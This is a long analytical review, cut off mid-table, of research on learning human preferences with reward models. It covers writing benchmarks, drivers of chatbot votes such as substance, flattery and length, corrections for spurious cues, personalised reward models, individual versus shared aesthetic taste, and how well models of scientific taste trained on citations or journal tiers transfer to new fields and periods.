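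In the final version, many training pairs contained two AI-written continuations of the same story, and the winner was the one generated with access to the human writer's continuation. Other pairs matched a human story with a deliberately damaged rewrite, such as one with a weaker ending. Training on about 100,000 pairs of various kinds raised one small language model's score from 53.5% to 75.0% and another's from 24.3% to 61.4%. The researchers suspect that the better model still treats a mix of very short and very long sentences, which is typical of human prose, as a sign of quality, because the stories it selected had even more of this mix than the correct answers did.

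### Why the results differ

| | WritingPreferenceBench | LitBench | StoryRMB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | 11 trained annotators | Reddit voters | Language models and people |
| Writers | Language models | People | Both |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Best model without training on similar pairs | 81.8% in English | 73% | 66.3% |
| Best model trained for the benchmark | None tested | 78% | 75.0% |
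| Main cue left in the test | Length | Tastes of one forum | Human or AI authorship |

Training models to judge writing helps, but it explains only part of the difference between good and poor results. On LitBench, the best trained model beats the best untrained one by five points. Untrained models also score much higher on LitBench than on the English pairs in WritingPreferenceBench. DeepSeek-R1 scores 71% on the first and 49% on the second, and o4-mini scores 70% and 57%. The prompts and answer formats differed, but most of the gap between the benchmarks probably comes from their pairs and labels.

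Amateur stories vary a great deal, and some of the losing ones have confusing plots or too many characters. WritingPreferenceBench compares texts by capable language models after a filter has removed the obvious failures, so fewer easy decisions remain. Its labels come from a handful of annotators applying a detailed scoring guide, while a Reddit vote total combines many readers' preferences, which reduces the effect of individual quirks. A model that has learned popular taste may therefore predict a crowd's votes well but the judgments of four trained annotators poorly. None of these studies trained a model on the annotators' judgments, so we don't know how much of their standard a model could learn.

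The editor's position is closer to the annotators' than to Reddit's, because she is one reader and may be choosing between stories that have already passed a first filter. She also has only 200 comparisons, while LitBench's 78% came from more than 40,000 that reflected the taste of thousands of people.

### What wins votes between chatbots

Further evidence on what people reward comes from *The State of HUMAINE* by Prolific, a company that sells human data. It covers results up to June 2026 from a project whose evaluators are a broad sample of the public in Britain and the United States. They talk to two anonymous chatbots about whatever they like and then say which was better. The data cover 51 chatbots and include 50,769 votes that named a winner.

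Prolific's researchers tried to predict the winner from the conversations' length, structure, hedging and flattery, along with quality scores from a language model. Accuracy reached at most about 66%. Models that used only a general numerical summary of each text reached about 59%. Using a language model that read both conversations side by side changed accuracy by about a point, even when it also had the voter's reasons for past votes.

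The researchers also showed a language model which chatbot had won and asked it to explain why. They turned its explanations into new features, such as whether the answer cited named sources or committed to a recommendation, and had the conversations scored on these features again, this time without revealing the winner. Adding the new scores made predictions 1.4 points worse. The explanations had sounded convincing only because the model had been given the result. A reasoning judge can also produce plausible reasons for a choice it made on some other basis, so its reasons need the same blind test before anyone treats them as a description of the evaluator's standard.

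Prolific also estimated how the odds of winning change with each feature. An odds ratio of 1.28 means that the odds of winning are 28% higher when one chatbot's side of the conversation exceeds the other's by one standard deviation on that feature. The pooled ratios combine all votes. The within-model ratios adjust for each chatbot's overall quality, so they come closer to the effect of the conversation itself.

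| Feature | Pooled odds ratio | Within-model odds ratio | Chance of winning an otherwise even contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substance (meeting the user's goal) | 1.49 | 1.28 | 56% |
| Flattery | 1.33 | 1.12 | 53% |
| Length | 0.94 | 0.96 | 49% |

Substance matters more than flattery, and extra length slightly lowers the chance of winning. In LitBench's raw votes, by contrast, the longer story usually won, so no fixed correction for length will suit every evaluator. People who want an answer may resent extra length that readers of fiction would welcome as detail.

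Flattery has a small effect that seems to be independent of quality. It is almost uncorrelated with substance, and its ratio stays about the same after controlling for substance. The pooled ratio of 1.33 falls when the analysis allows for each chatbot's strength, so the chatbots that usually win must flatter more on average. Prolific's explanation, that weak chatbots happen to flatter, can't be right as stated, because flattery from chatbots that usually lose would make the pooled ratio smaller. A reward model trained on the pooled votes would learn the larger ratio. The ratios describe associations, because nobody matched the conversations or changed one feature at a time. They may also partly reflect how the language model that supplied all the feature scores rates flattery or substance.

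### Why 66% may not be the limit

Prolific hasn't shown that 66% accuracy is an agreement ceiling, though it looks like one after so many attempts, because it hasn't yet asked the same people to judge the same conversations twice. For 66% to be the ceiling, people would have to repeat only 55% to 66% of their choices, depending on how much their certainty varies between pairs. Chatbot users who judged pairs again after three days repeated 68% of their choices, even with switches to a tie counted as failures, so they may well repeat more than 68% of votes that name a winner.

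The other explanation is that the predictors miss real differences between the chatbots. In close contests, the winner may be the chatbot that understood the person's circumstances or stayed good from turn to turn, and the measured features capture little of either. Prolific acknowledges both possibilities and plans a test–retest study to decide between them.

Prolific's report also notes that a single underlying factor accounts for 65% of the variation in voters' ratings, and suggests that this share is a natural ceiling on accuracy. But accuracy and share of variation are measured on different scales. A model that guesses gets 50% of choices right and explains none of the variation, so there is no reason for the two figures to match. Prolific also has a commercial interest in concluding that software can't predict people's preferences, though the planned retest could prove that conclusion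 wrong.

### Removing a cue

Once researchers have identified a false cue, they can add training pairs in which the rejected answer contains it. Bharadwaj and colleagues added jargon, vagueness or another cue to rejected answers, then trained the scoring models to prefer the original winners to the altered answers. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell by 23 points for vagueness and 17 for jargon, but only 3 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, because the models had not been overusing those two cues and the new pairs made them penalise the cues too much.

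Removing one cue can also increase a model's reliance on another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, point out that false cues tend to be correlated. An answer without hedging is shorter and sounds more confident, so a penalty on length can reward confidence. They prove that when a reward model is used to train a chatbot, no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that has overcorrected or shifted the problem to another cue. This holds even if the testers know the true quality of every answer, because the outcome depends on what the chatbot goes on to write. They surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported evidence to tell these outcomes apart.

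They also tested a published length correction on five reward models. Across all the answers in a standard set, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the four strongest models now favoured shorter answers, and length influenced three of those four more than it had before.

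## Can a model learn one person's taste?

The editor wants a model of her own taste, but most of the models described so far learned from many people. *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (Bethi, Jhade and colleagues, 2026) measured how much harder it is to predict one person's ratings than a group's. Five people had rated 477 paintings from 0 to 10, once for beauty and once for how much they liked them. About half the paintings were abstract, and the rest showed recognisable scenes, mostly landscapes. An image-recognition network turned each painting into 2,048 numbers, and a smaller network learned to predict the ratings from those numbers. Each model trained on 140 paintings of one kind and predicted the ratings of the remaining 99 of that kind.

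Some models learned the average of all five people's ratings. For within-rater prediction, a model learned one person's ratings and predicted the same person's ratings of new paintings. For cross-rater prediction, a model learned the average of four people's ratings and predicted the fifth person's. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual ratings, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

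| | Average of five people | One person, from their own ratings | One person, from the others' ratings | One person, from their own ratings turned into pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract, beauty | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Abstract, liking | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Representational, beauty | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Representational, liking | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

A person's own ratings were the better guide in three of the four rows. For the beauty of representational paintings, the other four people's ratings were better. This can happen even when people's tastes differ, because the cross-rater model learns from an average of four ratings, which contains less noise than a single rating.

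The models in the last column learned from pairs and did somewhat worse than those that learned from ratings, even with ten pairs per painting. Bethi and colleagues computed each pair from the ratings, counting the painting with the higher rating as the winner and skipping ties, so nobody actually compared two paintings. The experiment therefore measures how much information is lost when ratings are converted to choices. It can't show whether people judge more consistently when they compare, which is the main reason to collect comparisons.

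Real comparisons came only from a small separate survey, in which five people took an average of 10.7 seconds per comparison and 27.3 seconds per rating. Each person judged only five pairs of each kind, too few to measure consistency. The time saved also depends on how many comparisons each painting needs. Bethi and colleagues estimate that collecting five ratings for each of 1,000 paintings would take about 38 hours, while collecting ten comparisons for each would take about 30.

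### Why a group is easier to predict

Much of the drop from averages to individuals is a matter of arithmetic. In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, two people's ratings of the same abstract artworks correlated at only about 0.2. If that also holds for Bethi and colleagues' raters, about 20% of the variance in a person's ratings comes from taste they share with the others, and 80% from personal taste and noise. Averaging five people keeps the shared part and divides the rest by five, so the variance of the average is

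0.2 + 0.8/5 = 0.36

times that of one person's ratings. The spread, or standard deviation, is the square root of this, 0.6 times as large. A model that had learned only the shared taste would then correlate 0.6 times as well with one person's ratings as with the average. For the beauty of abstract paintings, that would be 0.6 × 0.65, or 0.39, almost exactly what the within-rater models achieved. So a model with no information about the individual would show about the same drop.

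Group averages agree with each other more than individuals do, and the gap grows with group size. *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure* collected beauty ratings for a standard set of images. The average ratings from two random halves of the participants correlated at 0.976, while the ratings of two individual participants correlated at only about 0.40 on average. A model can therefore predict a group's average accurately even when its members differ widely.

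How much people's tastes agree depends on what they are judging. *Continuous ratings of movie watching reveal idiosyncratic dynamics of aesthetic enjoyment* cites earlier results in which one person's ratings correlated with the average of everyone else's at 0.85 for faces, 0.60 for natural landscapes and 0.31 for artworks. Films show a similar difference. In *Visual features explain dynamic aesthetic experiences across distinct movie content*, a model trained on a group's moment-by-moment ratings predicted the ratings of viewers outside that group more accurately for the documentary *Home* than for *Loving Vincent*, an animated film made from oil paintings.

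### Starting from other people's preferences

Even when people's tastes differ widely, other people's data can provide a starting point. *PEBS* (2026) describes partial pooling as the classical fix for a reward model that fits only the average rater. With partial pooling, the model starts from a population prior, the preferences of people in general, and moves away from it only as far as one person's data justify.

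Suppose that readers in general give plot a weight of 1 and style a weight of 0.5. A new pair contains one story with a better plot and another with a better style, each by one point. The gap of 0.5 between their scores gives the well-plotted story a 62% chance of being the editor's choice, but she picks the stylish one. Training then looks for the weights that minimise

loss = −log P(all her choices) + (λ/2) × (sum of squared changes in the weights)

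The second term penalises any move away from the population's weights, and the researcher sets its strength, λ. If λ is 4, this one choice lowers the predicted chance that the evaluator picks the well-plotted story in similar pairs from 62% to 56%. If the evaluator makes the same choice in five such pairs, the weight on plot falls to 0.52, the weight on style rises to 0.98, and the predicted chance falls to 39%. A smaller λ would let the model adapt to her sooner but make it more sensitive to her mistakes.

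A model with only two personal weights needs few comparisons, but it can't represent a taste for unhappy endings. Giving it thousands of personal weights would solve that problem and require far more data than she has. The main methods for personalising reward models deal with this by finding a short description of each person:

- **LoRe** learns a small set of scoring rules from everyone's comparisons. Each person's score is a weighted mixture of those rules, so a new person needs only a few mixing weights.
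- **PAL** learns several typical sets of preferences, called prototypes, and represents each person as a blend of them.
- **VPL** trains a network to turn a person's comparisons into a short list of numbers, called a latent description. A shared scoring model then uses this list together with the answer it is scoring.
- **FSPO** puts some of a person's past choices into a language model's prompt. Training on many people's choices teaches the model to use such examples for someone new.
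- **SynthesizeMe** has a language model write a description of the person from their past choices. The description goes into the judge's prompt with a few informative examples.

*Rethinking Personalized Generation* (Ma, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) groups the first three methods together because each places a person in a low-dimensional space of preferences. These methods work well only if the editor's taste is a combination of tastes already in the training data. SynthesizeMe's description is in words, so she could at least read it and object.

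### Adding answers that nobody has judged

The editor also has 600 unread stories, which a model could use in training. Xu and colleagues' method, PerSPL, does this with unjudged chatbot answers. It first trains a personalised model on each person's labelled pairs. It then uses the scores of the answers the person chose and rejected to estimate how likely an answer with a given score is to be one they would choose. If the threshold is 80%, the method labels an unjudged answer good when the estimate is above 80%, labels it bad when the estimate is below 20%, and ignores the rest. A new model trains on the person's own labels and the estimated ones, and the process repeats. The same answer can get different labels for different people.

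The method needs scores that are comparable across prompts, which ordinary training on pairs doesn't guarantee. Xu and colleagues therefore add a penalty that pushes the two scores in each labelled pair towards an average of zero. In their earlier example, where one prompt's answers scored 101 and 100 and another's scored 1 and 0, both pairs would become 0.5 and −0.5. But the penalty also treats the answers to every prompt as equally good on average. If the editor's sea stories are better than her exile stories, the penalty makes that harder for the model to learn.

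Xu and colleagues tested the methods on two datasets of real people's choices. The first contained comparisons of Reddit post summaries, with 100 labelled pairs for each of 20 people in the main training and 50 for each of 20 new people. The second came from 38 active Chatbot Arena voters, with 25 pairs for each person in the main training and 12 for each new person.

| Pairwise accuracy | Summaries, people in training | Summaries, new people | Chatbot Arena, people in training | Chatbot Arena, new people |
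|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Bradley–Terry model for everyone | 63.2% | 64.3% | 80.3% | 78.1% |
| VPL | 57.0% | 56.9% | 64.9% | 61.9% |
| PAL | 56.9% | 56.4% | 58.4% | 58.4% |
| LoRe | 65.3% | 68.4% | 81.3% | 78.4% |
| PerSPL | 70.7% | 70.1% | 83.0% | 81.0% |

For summaries, PerSPL was six to eight points more accurate than the pooled model. Little of this gain came from the unjudged answers, since a version with neither them nor the penalty still reached 69.5% for people included in the main training. When Xu and colleagues used the unjudged answers without the penalty, accuracy fell to 63.7%. On Chatbot Arena, PerSPL was only about three points more accurate than the pooled model, and its results varied by two to three points between runs.

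VPL and PAL did worse than a pooled model, which ignores individual differences, but the comparison was unfair because they used much older and smaller language models to read the answers. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on an 8-billion-parameter model, using other selections of real people's choices, and they still did worse than a pooled model. The pooled model scored 67.2% on Chatbot Arena data and 63.3% on PRISM, another dataset of people's choices between chatbot answers, while VPL and PAL scored between 56% and 59%. A personalised method that fits individuals badly can evidently do worse than one that ignores their differences.

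P-GenRM is a reasoning judge that infers a person's criteria from past choices and then scores the answers. Its accuracy was 72.7% and 65.3%, or 75.9% and 68.1% when it averaged many separate judgments. It was more accurate with the person's own history than with other people's. When the judge added eight scores based on the person's own history, accuracy was 73.6% and 65.8%. When it used only eight scores based on the histories of the most similar other people, accuracy was 66.9% and 57.7%. These datasets were filtered for questions on which personal preferences matter, so the difference would probably be smaller on ordinary questions.

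### Fifteen comparisons from each researcher

Research proposals are a harder test because experts have little time and often disagree. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (October 2026), seven researchers in quantum algorithms each compared 25 pairs of proposals and stated their confidence in every choice. The model was trained on 15 of each researcher's comparisons and tested on the other ten. A language model wrote the proposals by recasting published papers as plans and their results as hypotheses.

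GPT-5.5 first scores each proposal from 0 to 3 on generality, novelty, importance, parsimony, depth and algorithmic complexity, and these scores are the same for every researcher. The population prior is a set of weights on these six criteria, plus rules for particular circumstances. The "population" was a panel of three language models that compared proposals using later evidence such as citations, and their majority vote determined the labels.

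The "hindsight" in the title refers to a teacher model's access to what happened after publication. The teacher uses this information to diagnose mistakes and suggest revisions to the scoring instructions and the rules. For example, it might find that a high novelty score rested on unsupported claims and suggest requiring stronger evidence for such a score. A screening step rejects revisions that reveal later results or need information unavailable at the proposal stage. The finished model can therefore judge a proposal before anyone carries it out.

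The method then adjusts the six weights to fit each researcher's 15 choices. If it keeps making the same kind of mistake, it may add a rule for that researcher. The rule must correct at least one wrong prediction among the choices held back from the fitting, without making any of the correct ones wrong.

The test measures order-consistent accuracy, with more weight on confident choices. A choice made with 90% confidence has a weight of 0.8, and one made with 60% has a weight of 0.2.

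| Version | Weighted score on real researchers |
|---|---|
| Population prior alone | 0.680 |
| Prior with personal weights | 0.679 |
| Full method, with personal weights and rules | 0.693 |
| Personal weights and rules with a random prior and the original scoring instructions | 0.670 |

The full method beats the prior alone by 0.013 (1.3 points), or about one of the 70 test pairs. Each score has a margin of error of at least 11 points, so the difference is well within chance. If exactly one of the two versions were right on a fifth of the pairs, reliably detecting a five-point improvement would take roughly 600 test pairs, or about 60 researchers with ten pairs each.

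The full method also beat FSPO (0.642), VPL (0.629) and LoRe (0.595), but the prior alone beat them too, so personal learning can't explain the lead. These three methods used much smaller language models than GPT-5.5. SynthesizeMe used GPT-5.5 and scored 0.477, although a prompted judge can lose points on this measure if its verdict changes with the order of the two options.

The last row of the table shows that with a random prior, the 15 comparisons brought the score to 0.670, nearly as high as the trained prior without any personal data. Either the trained prior or the personal data may be enough to find sensible weights for six criteria, so combining them may add little. Personal data seemed to help more when the starting point was weaker. With GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller model, the score rose from 0.538 with no comparisons to 0.648 after 13, then fell to 0.613 by 15. The choice of prior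 also mattered, since starting with a judge trained on citations led to a final score of 0.644.

Comparing two of the researchers shows what personal learning might add. They judged the same ten test pairs and made opposite choices in five. In one, the first researcher preferred a proposal on optimal quantum simulation and the second preferred one on randomised methods that use circuits efficiently. The population prior gives everyone the same answer, so it could not predict both researchers' choices correctly in any of those five pairs. Adjusting the weights let the model predict both choices correctly in one of the five, and adding personal rules increased that number to three.

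Correct predictions rose from four out of ten to eight for the first researcher but fell from seven to six for the second. The full method had become better at telling the two apart, but in two pairs where they agreed, it wrongly predicted that they would differ. This case was chosen as an illustration, and none of the researchers judged a pair twice, so some disagreements could be slips. Proposals in the test pairs may also have appeared in the training comparisons, which would make the test easier than judging entirely new work.

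The team also let 20 researchers from several fields explore proposals in an interactive system. When the personalised method and a language model prompted with the researcher's history recommended different proposals, the system showed both without saying which method had chosen each. Researchers engaged more with the personalised recommendation in 68% of the pairs where engagement differed. Engagement included opening, editing or adopting a proposal. This test didn't compare the personalised method with the population prior, so it doesn't show how much the personal adjustments contributed either.

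### When the person's wishes are known

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents a test in which the right choice between two answers depends on one user's wishes. It has 2,830 questions about arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user. Each question comes with a list of about five points that the user wanted the answer to cover. Gemini-3-Flash wrote one answer to cover those points and another to avoid them, and the test treats the first as the right choice. The evaluator is therefore a written account of one person's wishes, and the users did not choose between the answers themselves.

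No model scored above 76% in any of the three subject areas. Gemini-3-Flash did best, with 72% to 76%, though it may have had an advantage because it had written all the answers. Ma and colleagues conclude that current reward models struggle with personal preferences. But the models received no information about the user, so the scores show how often a general idea of a good answer matches a particular person's wishes. When Gemini-3-Flash received the list itself, it scored between 97.8% and 99.1%.

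Inferring those wishes from a person's past is the hard part. General reward models became less accurate when given the user's earlier posts. Their accuracy recovered, and often exceeded the original level, when another model first turned the posts into a predicted list of points. For models trained for personalisation, adding a profile of the user improved 12 of 15 results, by up to 7.4 points, with an 8-billion-parameter base model, but made several of the best results slightly worse with a 3-billion-parameter one.

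Five annotators checked the benchmark by rating the answers from 1 to 5. The preferred answers averaged between 4.8 and 4.9 for covering what the user wanted, and the rejected ones about 1.5. Ma and colleagues say that the answers differ only in this respect, but the rejected ones also scored 0.3 to 0.7 points lower on factual accuracy, relevance and helpfulness. Some of the accuracy above 50% may therefore come from ordinary differences in quality. The annotators divided the questions among themselves and had not asked them. Their ratings confirm that the preferred answers follow the lists and the rejected ones ignore them, but not that the users would have preferred the same answers.

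### Too little personal taste, or too little data?

The small gains from personal data have two possible explanations. People may share most of their taste and differ mainly through noise, in which case a population model is already close to the best possible. Or they may have stable individual tastes that 15 or 140 judgments are too few to reveal. Asking people to judge the same items twice can help distinguish the two. If people differed only through noise, a person's second ratings would agree with their own first ratings no better than with another person's.

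For art, people agree with themselves far more than with each other. In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, a person's two sets of ratings of abstract artworks correlated at 0.71 on average, compared with about 0.2 between people. For faces, the correlations were 0.80 and about 0.5. By the study's estimate, private taste accounts for about 75% of taste in abstract art and about 40% of taste in faces. People may have looked more consistent because they remembered their first ratings, but memory is unlikely to explain the whole gap for art.

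These correlations also give a rough limit for each kind of model. A perfect model of a person's stable taste would correlate with a single set of their ratings at √0.71, or 0.84, and a perfect model of shared taste alone would reach √0.2, or 0.45. Bethi and colleagues' best within-rater result for abstract paintings was 0.40. If their raters resembled the people in the other study, that model predicted no better than shared taste alone could, and it failed to learn most of the predictable part of personal taste. *Cross domain consistency of aesthetic preference-driven social behavior* predicted people's art ratings from their other art ratings with an average correlation of 0.55, which suggests that models can learn more, although the artworks and methods differed.

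For abstract art, the shortage of personal data is the better explanation. For chatbot answers, both explanations probably apply. A pooled model already predicts most choices, but the gap between using a person's own history and using similar people's is too large to dismiss as noise. For research proposals, nobody has measured how often a researcher repeats a choice, so the prior and the full method may score similarly because quantum researchers largely share a taste, or because ten test pairs per researcher were too few to detect the differences.

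The editor's 200 comparisons are more than any of the quantum researchers or the people in Xu and colleagues' two tests provided. They may be enough to adjust a few weights around a good prior, but probably not to learn her taste without one. She could also keep collecting comparisons, as the writer Gwern Branwen did for a model of his own musical taste. Before collecting more, she could judge 50 of her pairs again and ask a colleague to judge the same 50. If she repeats 80% of her choices and the colleague matches 78%, a model of readers like them would serve her nearly as well as a personal one. If she still repeats 80% but the colleague matches only 60%, she has a consistent taste that the colleague doesn't share and that a personal model could learn.

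## How far does a learned preference carry over to new subjects, periods and audiences?

Any model of the editor's taste will soon be applied to work unlike the 400 stories she compared. Next year's submissions may follow new fashions, a special issue may contain only poetry, and her successor may have different tastes. Accuracy in one of these cases is weak evidence of accuracy in the others, so each needs its own held-out data.

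### Six distances, and how to test them

| Distance | In the editor's case | What to keep out of training |
|---|---|---|
| New pairs of known items | Two stories she has compared with other stories | Only the pair itself |
| New items | Unread stories on a familiar theme | Every pair that contains those stories |
| New prompts | Stories written for a new theme | Every story on that theme |
| New subjects | Poems or essays | The whole genre |
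| Later periods | Next year's submissions | Everything after a cut-off date |
| Other audiences | Her successor's choices | Every judgment by the people in the test |

The list runs roughly from easy to hard, but real tests often change several things at once. Next year's submissions, for example, are new stories on new themes from a later period, so a drop in accuracy won't show which change caused it.

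A random split of pairs may test only the first distance. *Exploring QSAR models for activity-cliff prediction*, a chemistry paper about pairs of molecules, illustrates this with three items, A, B and C, which make three pairs. If A–B and A–C go into training and B–C into the test, the model has already seen both test items in training. Suppose the training pairs showed that B beat A and A beat C. A model that stored only a score for each item would then predict that B beats C, without using the text of either story.

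The leak grows with the number of comparisons per story. Suppose the editor had compared each of her 400 stories ten times, making 2,000 pairs, and put a random 80% of the pairs into training. Each story in a test pair would also appear in nine other pairs. The chance that none of those nine is in training is 0.2⁹, or about one in two million, so the test would contain practically no new stories. Her actual 200 pairs don't have this problem, because no story appears twice.

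The remedy is to divide the stories before dividing the pairs. If she had set aside 80 of the 400 stories, about 1,280 of the 2,000 pairs would join two training stories, 640 a training story and a new one, and only 80 two new stories. *An integration of deep learning with feature embedding for protein–protein interaction prediction* explains that Park and Marcotte, who worked on pairs of proteins, proposed testing these three groups separately. Strict tests use up a lot of data, which may be one reason they are rare. *Graph-Based Machine Learning for Predicting Drug–Drug Interactions* reviewed 60 studies of drug pairs and found that 57 did not discuss leakage, although that doesn't prove their results were wrong.

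Language models add another source of leakage, because their pretraining data may include the test items and other people's opinions of them. Only items published after the underlying model's release are certain to be absent from that data.

### Predicting which paper gets more citations

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* tests more of these kinds of transfer than any other study here. Its evaluator is the community of researchers who cite papers. The team built 720,341 training pairs from 2.1 million papers posted on a preprint site up to 2024, matching the papers in each pair by specialism and date. One paper in each pair had at least 8 fewer citations than the other, and at least 30% fewer. The judges were reasoning models that read titles and abstracts, and training rewarded them for naming the paper with more citations.

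The table gives order-consistent accuracy for the main model, a version of Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs, papers up to 2024 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Review scores at ICLR, a machine-learning conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention, such as news and social media | 78.1% | 86.3% |
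| Citations of biology preprints from another site | 65.0% | 70.6% |

The team excluded every paper in the first test from training, so that row measures accuracy on new items. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the same pairs without special training. The improvement from training was smallest in biology, where the trained model got nine more answers right out of 160.

### Training on computer science alone

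To test transfer between fields, the team also trained separate versions on only the computer science pairs, about a tenth of the total. The next table shows how many percentage points each model gained over its untrained version.

| Underlying model | Mathematics, trained on computer science only | Mathematics, trained on all fields | Physics, trained on computer science only | Physics, trained on all fields |
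|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 6.9 | 11.8 | 8.8 | 22.4 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 3.4 | 9.8 | 6.5 | 16.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 27.0 | 31.9 | 17.6 | 24.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 13.7 | 16.7 | 20.3 | 20.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 13.7 | 13.2 | 18.8 | 19.1 |

The larger Qwen3 model made well under half of its usual gain in both fields. The smaller number of training pairs explains little of this, because the model's gain in computer science fell only from 10.1 points to 9.3. It evidently needed physics pairs to learn what physicists cite. The two largest Qwen2.5 models, however, kept nearly all their gains without any physics pairs.

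The number of parameters each model uses at a time may explain the difference. The Qwen3 model uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion, while the Qwen2.5 models use all of theirs. Within the Qwen2.5 family, leaving out the other fields lowered accuracy across the whole test by 6.7 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 4.4 at 7 billion and 0.3 at 14 billion, and made no real difference at 32 billion. A larger model probably starts with more knowledge of physics and mathematics, and the computer science pairs may be enough to teach it to use that knowledge.

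On papers from 2025, however, the Qwen3 model did better than Qwen2.5. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, trained on all fields, scored 81.5% on the main test but 73.9% on the 2025 papers. In computer science it fell from 82.7% to 70.7%. The Qwen3 model stayed at about 83% overall. Both were trained on the same pairs, but Qwen2.5 came out in September 2024 and this version of Qwen3 in July 2025, so Qwen3's pretraining data probably included more about what computer scientists were working on in 2025.

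Qwen2.5's success across fields may come partly from recognising famous papers in the main test. Training on the computer science pairs may teach a large model to pick whichever paper it recognises, which would help in every field but not with papers written after the model's release. Recognition can't be the whole explanation, because in physics the 32-billion-parameter model lost less than two points on the 2025 papers. Qwen3 doesn't seem to rely on recognition either, since it scored 81.4% on papers from September to December 2025, after its own release. Using 2025 physics papers to test the Qwen2.5 versions trained only on computer science would help to show how much recognition contributes.

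### How much of the gain is better judgment?

Because these figures are order-consistent, a model can gain points just by choosing the same paper when the order is swapped. The smallest Qwen2.5 model rose from 5.3%, below the 25% expected from random guessing, to 61.9%. Before training, it probably picked the same position nearly every time or failed to answer in the required form. The effect on the main model is harder to estimate. If, for example, it changed its answer on 15% of pairs before training and 5% afterwards, and half of those pairs are counted as correct, its ordinary accuracy would have risen from 77.2% to 85.2%, a gain of 8 points instead of 13.

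The test pairs are also easier than many real decisions. In the main test, the winner has at least 32 more citations than the loser and at least twice as many. The review-score test is easier still. The team removed the conference submissions on which reviewers disagreed most or felt least confident, then kept only the top and bottom tenth of each year's ratings. The median gap was 6.1 points on a ten-point scale, roughly an 8 against a 2. So the 88.5% result doesn't show that the model predicts reviewers' ratings better than it predicts citations, and it is weak evidence of how the model would do on borderline submissions, where a conference most needs help.

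Citations also depend on how well known the authors are and how popular the topic is. The judge doesn't see authors' names, but a paper's topic and wording can hint at who wrote it. The team therefore made 541 pairs in which both papers were by the same computer science professor, in the same specialism and from the same quarter of the year, and another 245 pairs with closely matched topics. Training still improved both Qwen3 models by 8.3 to 11.8 points on these pairs, so well-known authors and popular topics can't explain the whole gain. However, the author test may include papers the models saw in training, because the team describes removing papers that are in the main test pool but doesn't mention removing those used in training.

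Even a perfect score would show only that the model predicts how a community receives papers. In one published example, the judge favours a paper on an optimisation algorithm partly because such algorithms stay relevant longer than methods for producing training data. That forecast is sensible, but it applies equally to good and mediocre papers on the same subject. Citations, review scores and online attention also come from overlapping groups of people who influence each other, so accuracy on all three is weaker evidence of a general standard than it looks.

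The team then used a small version of the judge to train an idea generator. Three language models preferred the trained generator's ideas to the untrained version's for 81.5% of test papers. Nobody carried out the ideas, and in its instructions the team also asked the three models which idea would attract more citations.

### Learning from journal decisions

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, object that citations take years to build up and depend on a journal's prestige and the authors' connections. They trained models on an earlier judgment, the decision to publish a paper in a particular journal, so the evaluator is again a community, the field's editors and reviewers. Experts sorted the journals of eight social sciences into four tiers, and the researchers reduced each article to a short pitch with its question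 and theory but no methods, results or names. The models learned to predict its journal's tier from the pitch, so they trained on labels for single items rather than comparisons.

The best model in each field scored between 55.0% in public administration and 85.5% in psychology, compared with 25% for guessing. In management, the four trained models scored between 55.0% and 59.2%, while a majority vote of 48 journal editors and editorial board members was right 41.6% of the time, excluding ties. Models did worse with written reasoning in this study, unlike in the citation study. A model that learned by trial and error to reason before answering reached only 40.3%.

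The models lost much of this accuracy in other fields. GPT-4.1, trained on management, fell from 55.0% to an average of 37.9% in the other seven fields, and a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters fell from 59.2% to 32.4%. GPT-4.1 also lost less accuracy than the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano when the researchers cut the management pitches down to brief statements. GPT-4.1 still scored 49.2%, while GPT-4.1-nano dropped from 57.5% to 33.3%.

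The models may have partly learned to recognise journals. The management data come from only 19 journals, each with its own usual subjects, and knowing those subjects would help a model predict the tier in management but not in psychology. Gong and colleagues cite untrained models' near-chance scores as evidence against such surface cues. These scores don't rule the cues out, because a model can use them only after training has linked them to tiers.

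Performance fell less on articles from a later period than on articles from a new field. A model trained on management articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on articles published after June 2025, compared with 58.3% for a model trained on recent articles. However, the older training set was also smaller, and the test had only 120 articles. The model trained on older articles put about 50% too many articles in the top tier, which the researchers attribute to journals becoming more selective.

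Pairwise comparisons would be less sensitive to a rising bar, because if the bar rises equally for every article, their order stays the same. Chatbot Arena's voters, for example, rejected more answers over time but chose the stronger chatbot about as often as before. Some of the drop between fields may also come from models misjudging where the tiers begin and end. Before training, GPT-4.1 sorted management pitches into tiers about as well as chance, yet it picked the pitch from the higher-tier journal in 76.0% of pairs. Training on tiers, without any comparisons, raised that to 84.3%. A model can therefore be bad at assigning tiers in a new field and still rank papers there fairly well.

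### Other people's comparisons

For the paintings in the previous section, other people's ratings predicted one person's taste about as well as that person's own ratings did. Chatbot data are harder to interpret because comparisons from another group usually also involve different questions and answers. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained scoring models on one collection of comparisons and tested them on others. The table gives pairwise accuracy for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on three collections about helpfulness.

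| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
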